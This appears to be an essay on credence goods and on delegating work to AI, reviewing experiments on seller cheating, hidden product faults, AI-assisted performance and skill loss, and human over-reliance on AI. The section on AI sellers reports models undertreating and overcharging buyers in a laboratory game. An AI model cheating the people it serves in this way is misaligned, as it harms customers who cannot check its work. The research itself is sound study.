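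Buyers in Akerlof's used-car market learn a car's quality after driving it for a while. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can judge by inspection before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them.

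*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists use the term "credence good" in two senses. In the first, buyers can see how well a product works but not whether they needed it, as with a driver's new brake pads. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins.

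The clinic's software fits all of these categories at once. The receptionist can look at the calendar's layout before buying and will learn within a week whether bookings work, but she may never learn whether the patient list is secure or whether the program needed the complete rewrite that a consultant sold her.

### Two safeguards that should each be enough

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) models markets in which the seller also diagnoses the buyer's problem. The buyer has either a small problem or a big one and does not know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the small problem, while an expensive treatment fixes either. A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), by giving the expensive treatment for a small problem (overtreatment), or by charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap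 one (overcharging).

The model has two possible safeguards. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment the seller gave, so the seller can charge only for that one. Verifiability is much weaker than verification in the usual sense. A mechanic who hands over the old part has shown that he replaced it, but not that it needed replacing.

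Figures from a later experiment by Dulleck and colleagues show how the safeguards work. Big and small problems are equally likely, and solving either is worth 10 points to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Anyone who does not trade gets 1.6 points.

With no safeguard, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to the buyer on average. Prices are whole numbers, so the buyer gains from trading only if the higher price is 3 or less. But at 3 the seller makes 1, which is less than he gets by staying out of the market, so they don't trade.

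Under liability, the seller has to fix whatever is wrong. He gives the cheap treatment when it is enough, because the expensive one would cost him more without bringing in more money. He still charges the higher price every time, but the buyer knows this and will pay up to 8 for a guaranteed cure.

Verifiability keeps sellers honest through the prices they set. If the cheap treatment costs a seller 2 and the expensive one costs him 6, charging 6 and 8 earns him 4 on the first and 2 on the second, so a wary buyer expects him always to give the cheap one. If he charges 6 and 10, he makes 4 either way and has no reason to give the wrong treatment. Buyers who see this will trade with him, so he does best by setting prices that earn him the same profit on both treatments.

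| Safeguard | Treatment given | Price | Buyer gets on average | Seller gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Liability | The right one | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Verifiability | The right one | 6 or 10 | 2 | 4 |

The two safeguards work equally well in the model, but the buyer has to do much more under verifiability. Under liability, he only has to compare the price with what a cure is worth to him. Under verifiability, he has to know what each treatment costs the seller, work out which is more profitable, and trust a seller who profits equally from both to choose the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call the assumption that buyers know these costs very strong.

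### What happened in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played for 16 rounds and were paid according to their points. The experiment had 16 versions, which covered every combination of whether there was liability, whether there was verifiability, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers had a choice of sellers.

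When buyers could neither choose nor recognise sellers, they traded about half the time without liability and more than 80 per cent of the time with it. The groups achieved less than 20 per cent of the possible gain from trade without liability and more than 80 per cent with it.

Verifiability alone made no significant difference to either figure. Sellers undertreated 53 per cent of the buyers with big problems when there was no safeguard, and 60 per cent with only verifiability. Sellers seldom chose the prices that would have kept them honest, and most chose prices that rewarded undertreatment.

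Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable. Letting buyers recognise sellers had little effect overall. Verifiability helped somewhat when buyers could choose between sellers they recognised. It raised the share of the possible gain that these groups achieved from 14 to 46 per cent, according to figures that *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) takes from this experiment. Even then, sellers undertreated 36 per cent of the buyers with big problems.

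Some sellers were more honest than the model predicts. With no safeguard, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in every round. So the clinic might well get honest service from a seller who could cheat it, but it would be unwise to count on that.

The experiment probably overstates how well liability protects buyers. Its rules made undertreatment impossible, whereas in a real market the buyer has to notice that the treatment failed and prove it, and the seller has to be able to pay.

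### AI systems as sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), about 600 people played a similar game as buyers, one round under each rule. The seller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, which Erlei told to care only about the seller's earnings. The model undertreated whenever the rules allowed it.

With no safeguard, 66 per cent of buyers traded when the sellers were human, compared with 44 to 50 per cent when they were AI systems. Buyers were right to be wary of the AI sellers, since in one version four buyers earned an average of 3.58 points between them, when they would have earned 6.4 by all staying out of the market. When sellers were liable, 77 or 78 per cent of buyers traded with either kind of seller. The AI sellers still charged high prices in most versions, because liability protects buyers from bad work but not from overpaying.

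This shows the effect of a selfish instruction, which most companies would not give an AI system so bluntly. In another of Erlei's experiments, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI system and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers who told their systems to maximise the total earnings of both sides won customers from selfish sellers, and these markets did better than markets with only human sellers. When buyers could not see the goal, the advantage disappeared. Buyers in the experiment could believe what they read about the goal, but a clinic reading a company's description of its AI system would need a reason to believe it.

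The clinic might instead have an AI system do its buying. Erlei and Meub used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller and found that it judged sellers' incentives poorly. Over 16 rounds, the AI buyers chose sellers mostly for their low prices and kept buying from those who undertreated them nearly every time. Verifiability sometimes made things worse, reducing the share of the possible gain that the market achieved from 47 to 9 per cent when sellers had no stated goal and buyers could not recognise them.

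The AI sellers in these simulations cheated even without being told to be selfish. But the instructions described the sellers only as "Player A" and told the model to find a strategy for the game, so it may have treated undertreatment as a legitimate move. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would behave if a clinic asked it for a secure program. Telling the sellers to maximise everyone's earnings almost eliminated undertreatment, but they then charged so little that they lost money.

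### Cheating outside the laboratory

Researchers can measure overtreatment in real markets by sending in customers whose needs they already know. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. More than a quarter recommended treating him. Dentists with appointments available soon were more likely to do so.

Some of these dentists may have sincerely thought that he needed a filling. But there is no obvious reason for sincere mistakes to become more common when a dentist has spare time, so money probably explains part of the difference. This also casts some doubt on hourly rates, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest may give garages the same margin on every job. A busy mechanic may earn as much from two short jobs as from one long one, but a mechanic with an empty afternoon earns more by finding extra work.

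Sellers may also treat customers differently depending on how much they think the customers know. In a field experiment with taxis in Athens, Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) found that drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. That comparison is less convincing, because doctors' families may be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

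### Are most household goods bad?

The cheating in these studies is deliberate, but a product can also be worse than it should be because nobody would notice an improvement. Wentworth thinks this is true of most things people own. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he lists objects in his house, including a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. Since he did not know about these faults when he bought it, the manufacturer had no reason to remove them. He gives this as another reason to doubt that people can safely delegate AI safety research to AI systems.

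His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows air from the room out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. A buyer can feel the cold air but can't tell how much cooler the room would be with a two-hose model. He and Christiano had argued at length about how bad single-hose models are and about the official energy ratings, which are supposed to make this kind of comparison for the buyer.

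A commenter replied that a buyer with little time wants a purchase that improves his life, and that it matters little if weeks of research would have found a better one. When the commenter looked into popular products, he mostly learned about good features he had not noticed.

Wentworth and the commenter can both be right. Suppose that a chair costs $100 and would be worth $300 to its buyer, but a hidden fault reduces its value to $240. The chair is still worth buying, because the buyer gains $140. But the fault was also worth removing, because that would have added only $20 to the price and raised the buyer's gain to $180.

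Wentworth's claim is therefore a poor argument against relying on other people's products in general, since a house full of slightly bad things is much better than an empty one. The claim matters more when a hidden fault can do more harm than the product does good. For example, one leak of patient records could easily outweigh years of convenient booking.

It is unclear how common such faults are. Wentworth agrees that people could test his claim but says it would be expensive, because someone would have to research many products in depth. A smaller test would be to pick twenty household objects at random, ask specialists what is wrong with each, and find out how much the owners would have paid to avoid those faults.

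### What can take the place of the buyer's judgement

Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. They protect buyers in different ways, so the clinic needs to know which would work for a particular fault.

A warranty is a private form of liability. It makes the seller pay for bad work, so he has a reason to do good work even when the buyer cannot recognise it. It helps only if the fault appears before the warranty ends and the buyer can prove who caused it. Wentworth gives the example of a product that works only if each of 100 workers does his part correctly. If it fails, finding out who made the mistake can be a large project. The clinic could have similar trouble if its data leaked from a program that an AI system wrote, a consultant modified and a third company hosted.

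The seller also has to be able to pay for the harm. Suppose a leak would do $500,000 of harm, and the programmer liable for it has only $50,000. A $2,000 security review would reduce the chance of a leak from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The review prevents $4,000 of expected harm but saves the programmer only $400, so he has no financial reason to do it.

Insurance can fix this. An insurer who covered the whole $500,000 could charge the programmer about $4,000 less if he had the review done, which would cover the cost of the review. However, the insurer would then face the clinic's problem of telling a serious review from a superficial one, though with more money and expertise to deal with it.

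Insurers face Akerlof's problem if they cannot tell good risks from bad. He thought this was why older Americans had trouble buying medical insurance. He argued that as premiums rise, healthy people drop out and the remaining customers cost more to cover. In a 1956 survey, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 per cent of those over 65 did. Retirement could also explain some of this difference, because many people had insurance through their jobs.

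Insurance can also make cheating easier. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about 70 euros, but more than 80 per cent higher when the shop heard an insurer would pay. The difference came mostly from unnecessary parts and charges for hours nobody had worked.

Standards and licences let one expert judge a product on behalf of many buyers, although a standard covers only what its writers thought to measure. If an audit costs $20,000 and 500 clinics use the same program, each clinic's share is $40. This is an advantage of buying a finished program, because a clinic that had an AI system write one for it alone would have to pay for the whole audit.

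Buyers can check a seller's reputation with almost no effort or expense, but it reflects only what earlier customers noticed, so a mechanic who replaces engines that work fine can get excellent reviews. Reputation also gives little protection against a seller who is about to leave the market, or against a disaster so rare that most of the seller's customers have never experienced it.

None of these remedies works well for faults that go unnoticed. A clinic that does not know its records have leaked won't claim on a warranty or write a bad review, and the insurer won't learn that its premium was too low. Somebody has to look for such faults, preferably somebody who gains nothing by finding them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that separating doctors from pharmacies removes a doctor's reason to prescribe unnecessary drugs. Similarly, the clinic could pay one engineer only to inspect its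 program and a different one to make any repairs. This costs more, because two people have to learn how the program works.

Payment after the event is also inadequate when no seller or insurer could cover the loss, or when money would not undo it. Compensating patients for a leak does not make their records secret again. In such cases the precautions have to come first, such as an inspection that the program must pass before anyone uses it. The clinic can also limit the harm from a leak by keeping diagnoses out of the booking program. A leak of names and appointment times would still embarrass some patients, but it would not expose their medical histories.

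## Experiments on what people achieve with help they do not understand

Customers of a computer repair shop do not understand their computers, but they assume that the technician does. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment on whether a product can improve without anyone understanding it.

### Improving a wheel by trial and copying

Derex and colleagues gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke that the student could slide in or out. The wheel rolled down a sloping track one metre long, and students earned more money the faster it rolled. The students worked in chains of five, with five tries each. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds before starting.

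Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154. Each student also predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 correct predictions and the fifth students 4.5, so the students' understanding did not improve as the wheels got faster.

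In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory of the wheel for the next student. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where its centre of mass starts. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors made better predictions about it and worse ones about the other, probably because they had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

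Critics have mostly disputed how little the students understood. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every way. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports a rerun in Gothenburg and argues that participants arrived with some idea of which arrangements were reasonable, then eliminated the worse ones. Another experiment in the same framework found that understanding did help performance improve, according to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*.

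The critics seem right that the students needed some understanding at the start. But their understanding did not have to grow for the wheels to improve, because every try ended with an exact measurement and a bad wheel wasted only a few seconds. A receptionist could similarly improve the clinic's appointment reminders by trying different wordings and counting how many patients turn up. She could not improve the security of the patient list this way, because she would have nothing to count.

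Reasoning about causes may also matter more for some products than for others. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people with no experience of basket-making planned and built usable baskets, and some could improve their designs without seeing anyone else's. According to the same paper, people are unlikely to work out how an object was made from the finished product when its construction is hard to see.

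### Overrating what one understands

People can be wrong about whether they understand something. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how some of them worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, apparently because they discovered gaps as they wrote. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

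Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge how well they know facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than how well they understand mechanisms. General overconfidence therefore does not fully explain why people think they understand mechanisms better than they do. Someone who uses a toilet every day knows the procedure well, and may mistake this for knowing how the toilet works.

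Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, suggests that people get by with rough frameworks for how things work, together with an ability to judge and rely on other people's knowledge. If so, overestimating how well one understands a toilet does little harm while it works, but such overestimates do more harm when someone decides whether to attempt a repair or approve a change. A doctor who has used a booking program for a year might feel qualified to approve a new version of it. Asking her to write down how the program stores an appointment would be a quick way to check whether she is.

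### When a group loses a technique

Some techniques, unlike the wheel, provide no quick measurement of how well they work. Joseph Henrich's best-known example is manioc, a root that can contain cyanide. People in parts of the Amazon prepare it in a long series of steps without knowing what each step is for. If a cook skips a step, the food may taste fine but slowly poison people over years, so she would learn little by experimenting and does better to copy her elders faithfully.

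This works only while there are people to copy. Henrich argued in 2004 that isolated groups can lose techniques because they have too few people to learn from. His main case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia some 10,000 years before Europeans arrived. In that time, the Tasmanians seem to have stopped making bone tools, fishing spears, nets and cold-weather clothing.

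In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. The average rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly easy skill with α/β = 5, this takes about 83 people. For a hard skill with α/β = 9, it takes about 4,550. A group of 1,000 would therefore keep improving at the easy skill and gradually lose the hard one, even though each person learned as well as people in larger groups.

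In support of this, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported in 2010 that among ten island societies in Oceania, those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that population size does not predict the complexity of tools among hunter-gatherers in general, and that the model makes unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. Some archaeologists also think that the Tasmanians gave up fish because fattier food, such as seal, was worth more in a cold climate, which would mean that they stopped making fishing spears by choice.

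The model shows that a group could lose skills in this way, but Tasmania is weak evidence that this has happened, because it is a single case with several possible explanations. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when materials run out or the task changes. The clinic's program would have the same weakness at a second branch.

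### Consultants doing work they could not do alone

Trials of AI help can test these ideas more directly, because researchers can randomly assign help and then take it away. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing a new kind of shoe, consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent better. On a business case chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

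The consultants could do these ordinary consulting tasks without help, so the trial measured improvements in speed and quality rather than an ability to do new kinds of work. Its list of what the model did badly is now mainly of historical interest.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a later trial at the same firm, which tested whether consultants could do a different job. The researchers recruited 986 consultants in 2024, and 487 of them finished the two data-science tasks they received. More than 60 per cent had never coded or knew only the basics. Half the recruits got GPT-4 and some training in using it, while the others got training in Google and the websites programmers usually consult. The tasks were cleaning and analysing data with code, answering questions about statistics, and predicting football results. The researchers designed each task so that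 GPT-4 could help, but a consultant who simply passed on its answer would fail.

Consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. In coding, they scored 14 points below the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI, while the other consultants scored 63 points below. This is good evidence that GPT-4 extended what the consultants could do, because 90 minutes with a search engine was not nearly enough for most of those without it to do the work.

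However, the coding score counted correct steps, and only five of the 167 consultants who submitted the task with GPT-4's help got everything right, while nobody without it did. Giving consultants GPT-4 would have helped an employer a lot if a mostly correct analysis was enough, but it would rarely have produced the exact answer.

Afterwards, all the consultants answered five questions about data science without AI. Those who had used GPT-4 did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the model to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while worn. They found no harm to unaided ability either, though five questions after a few hours' work could have missed a small effect in either direction. Several of the researchers worked for Boston Consulting Group or OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

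### Programmers who could already do the work

The sixteen experienced programmers in the trial mentioned earlier could certainly do the tasks alone. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had them list jobs on their own open-source projects and then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Jobs took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent. The trial measured speed, so it provides little evidence about whether AI would help someone do a job that was beyond them.

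METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so neither estimate rules out a slowdown.

METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some jobs for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to nine and a half hours each and the other two to one hour each. Over all ten jobs, AI saves 22 per cent of the time. If he holds back the last two because he does not want to do them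 by hand, the measured saving will be only 5 per cent.

An outside analysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this explanation some support. It estimates a 6 per cent speedup overall, but 12 per cent on the jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can predict where AI will help, it would probably have helped a good deal with the jobs they held back. METR still calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup has grown.

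When time is limited, working faster can extend what people can do. One developer told METR that AI could finish some jobs in two hours that would take him twenty, and that he kept these jobs out of the measurements. If he is right, AI lets him do in a morning something he otherwise could not do that day. But those times were not measured, and the trial of early 2025 found that developers' estimates of their own speed are unreliable.

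### Novices in a laboratory

A physical laboratory is a harder test of AI help because people still have to turn a correct answer into correct work at the bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a set of biology tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

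The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial provided little evidence about the main outcome. The data are compatible with AI making people anywhere from a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. Other measures favoured AI slightly. Participants with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants with AI than without it reached the step. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

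The trial therefore does not show that AI enabled novices to do this work, though it may have helped them get further. The participants seem to have reached a similar view. Those with AI thought less of its help by the end than they had in the second week, and both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource.

### What people can do once the help is gone

Schools care more than employers about what people can do without help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise mathematics with or without GPT-4, then take an exam without AI. Students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Others used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice than students without AI and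 about as well in the exam.

Adults showed a similar effect within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to solve problems with fractions. Some had a sidebar with the AI model GPT-5, which had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, while those who had always worked alone solved 74 per cent.

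Part of that gap came from the researchers' rule for whom to count. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which excluded 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, where weak participants could pass by copying answers. In a second experiment, they excluded people on the basis of a test before anyone got help. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, but it remained statistically significant. Participants in the AI group also reported how they had used it:

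| Use of the AI | Number of people | Later problems solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for answers | 189 | 65 per cent |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76 per cent |
| None, though available | 37 | 89 per cent |
| No access (control group) | 277 | 77 per cent |

Comparing everyone who had access to the AI with everyone who did not is safer than comparing people who asked it for answers with people who asked for hints, because chance decided who had access, but people chose how to use it. Those who chose not to use the AI did much better than the control group, and the AI can hardly have caused this. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that the preliminary test of three easy problems missed. Some of the people who asked for answers were probably less able or less motivated.

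The participants also had little reason to try, because they earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong. Liu and colleagues think that people became less willing to persist. That is still a result, but it is different from losing the ability to do fractions, and nobody tested the participants again a week later.

Programmers who use AI while learning something new for work are a closer parallel to delegation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which the paper describes as a 17 per cent difference. They were not significantly faster, although all 26 finished both tasks and four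 of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without AI made more mistakes and learned by fixing them. If so, this supports Catalini and colleagues' prediction that good checkers will become scarcer.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. Four programmers who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86 per cent, but took 24 minutes. The groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so these results are better treated as ideas to test in a trial than as advice.

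Current coding tools edit the program directly, so people have less to do than they did with that assistant. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer-science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well. Novices with the agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students. When all the students had to extend their games with only the chatbot's help, those who had used the agent did not do much better than the others, despite starting with better code.

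Half of the questions about understanding required students to recall or recognise parts of their code without looking at it, which programmers seldom need to do. Extending the game is closer to real work. Balepur and colleagues found that students who had used the agent did worse on this task than chatbot users whose original code had been equally good. This comparison is hard to interpret because a student who wrote good code with only the chatbot is probably more able than one who got equally good code from the agent. It is clearer that the agent users gained little lasting advantage from their better start. Some students may realise that they cannot fully check what agents produce. In a survey of 33 students who had used coding agents for an assignment, *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found that 79 per cent thought agents made them more productive, while 36 per cent thought they could judge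 whether the code was correct.

Not every trial found a loss. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm when people who had worked on a business problem with AI then answered questions about it without AI. Participants with less education did modestly better than similar people who had not used AI at all. But the questions concerned the problem they had just worked on, so people whom AI had helped to a better solution had more to report and could have answered well by remembering it, without having become better at solving new problems.

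Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but the people who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams without it, but the two also differed in format, timing and stakes. Studies of working doctors have the same problem, including one that found unaided detection during colonoscopies had declined. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients, and proposes giving such tools to teams in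 random order.

Losing the ability to work unaided matters only to people who had that ability, or would have acquired it, and who may need it later. The hospital physicist who replaced the seed inventory program had no web-development skills to lose, but a trainee programmer who expects to supervise AI-written code in five years has much more at stake.

### How quickly the findings go out of date

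AI companies release models faster than researchers can run and publish trials. Shen and Tamkin published their results in January 2026, but their assistant ran on GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Balepur and colleagues published in July 2026 on help from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, although they used the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the students' code. Liu and colleagues published their trial of help from GPT-5 about eight months after the model's release. None of these trials gave people help from a model released in 2026.

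In less than a year between METR's two trials, the estimated effect of AI tools went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size for returning developers. The reversal is not certain, because the ranges overlap slightly and the developers chose different tasks, but anyone who cited the slowdown as a fact about AI tools in 2026 would be relying on outdated evidence.

People who will work without AI are also getting harder to find. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly because they expected a ban to fail. So trials of the newest tools may increasingly compare one kind of AI help with another, which would not show how much people can do without any help.

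Results about assisted ability will probably go out of date first. A task that GPT-4 handled badly in 2023 may be easy for a later model, and the consultants' 19-point loss would then disappear. Results about unaided ability may hold for longer, because that ability depends on how much people practise, and a better model could lead them to practise even less. Losses in unaided ability appeared with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which is some evidence for this, though all the trials were short.

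Hong and colleagues' result may or may not hold with newer models. Their participants often failed to get accurate answers from the models on the more specialised tasks, and newer models might correct this. But the novices also had to work with their hands, and more accurate written answers may help less with that. Repeating the trial with current models would help to show whether better answers change the result, though it would need far more than 153 people if only about one in seventeen finishes the main sequence.

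## Experiments on whether people can tell good work from bad

Nearly all the consultants who coded with GPT-4's help submitted work with at least one mistake, presumably without noticing it. Other experiments test directly whether people notice such mistakes, by showing participants an AI system's answers, some right and some wrong, and recording which ones they accept.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

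Experiments usually measure over-reliance by the share of wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance by the share of right answers they reject. Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a doctor working alone gets 70 right. When she sees the system's answers, she accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 80 per cent and her under-reliance is 10 per cent. Rejecting a yes-or-no answer means giving the other one, so her 4 rejections of wrong answers are also correct, giving her 76 right in total. That is more than the 70 she gets alone, but fewer than the 80 she would get by accepting every answer.

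Researchers therefore also ask whether a person and a system together beat the better of the two alone, which they call synergy or complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

L(team) < min(L(person), L(system))

where L measures the errors on a set of questions with known answers. The doctor and the system make 24 errors together, while she makes 30 alone and the system makes 20, so they fail this test. To pass it, she would have to reject more wrong answers than right ones. That gets harder as systems improve. If the system gets 99 questions right, a doctor who catches its one mistake but also rejects two right answers does worse than the system alone.

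### Whether people and AI systems do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that used different scores, it expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

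The average combines gains and losses. When the person alone was better than the AI, the two together beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, they fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. With bird photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a system at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

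The type of task mattered too. The combination scored 0.27 below the better of the person and the AI working alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each answered the whole question and the person then chose between the answers.

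These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, from before systems that write text and code became common. They also left out tasks that people could do only with AI, such as writing software at the clinic.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The overall pattern therefore has not changed with the newer systems, although the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it will lag behind the latest models.

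Some details did change. AI now improved people's scores most on decisions, where it was much better than people working alone, and creative work no longer stood out in the main findings. Experiments that divided the parts of a task between the person and the AI had better results on both measures. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the results.

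AI agents did nearly all the work on the 2026 review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, so the review is itself an example of delegation. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different company, did the same and found no wrong figures among the extracted results. If one paper in ten had contained a wrong figure, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance that a sample of 30 included none of them. Frequent errors are therefore unlikely, provided the second system could recognise them, but there could still be occasional ones.

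### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review people gained more from AI that explained its answers. That gain does not establish that explanations help people catch mistakes, because if a system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased agreement with AI whether or not it was right.

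Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that people skip checking when it takes too much effort. They asked 340 people which exit led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in about one maze in five. Half the participants also saw a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

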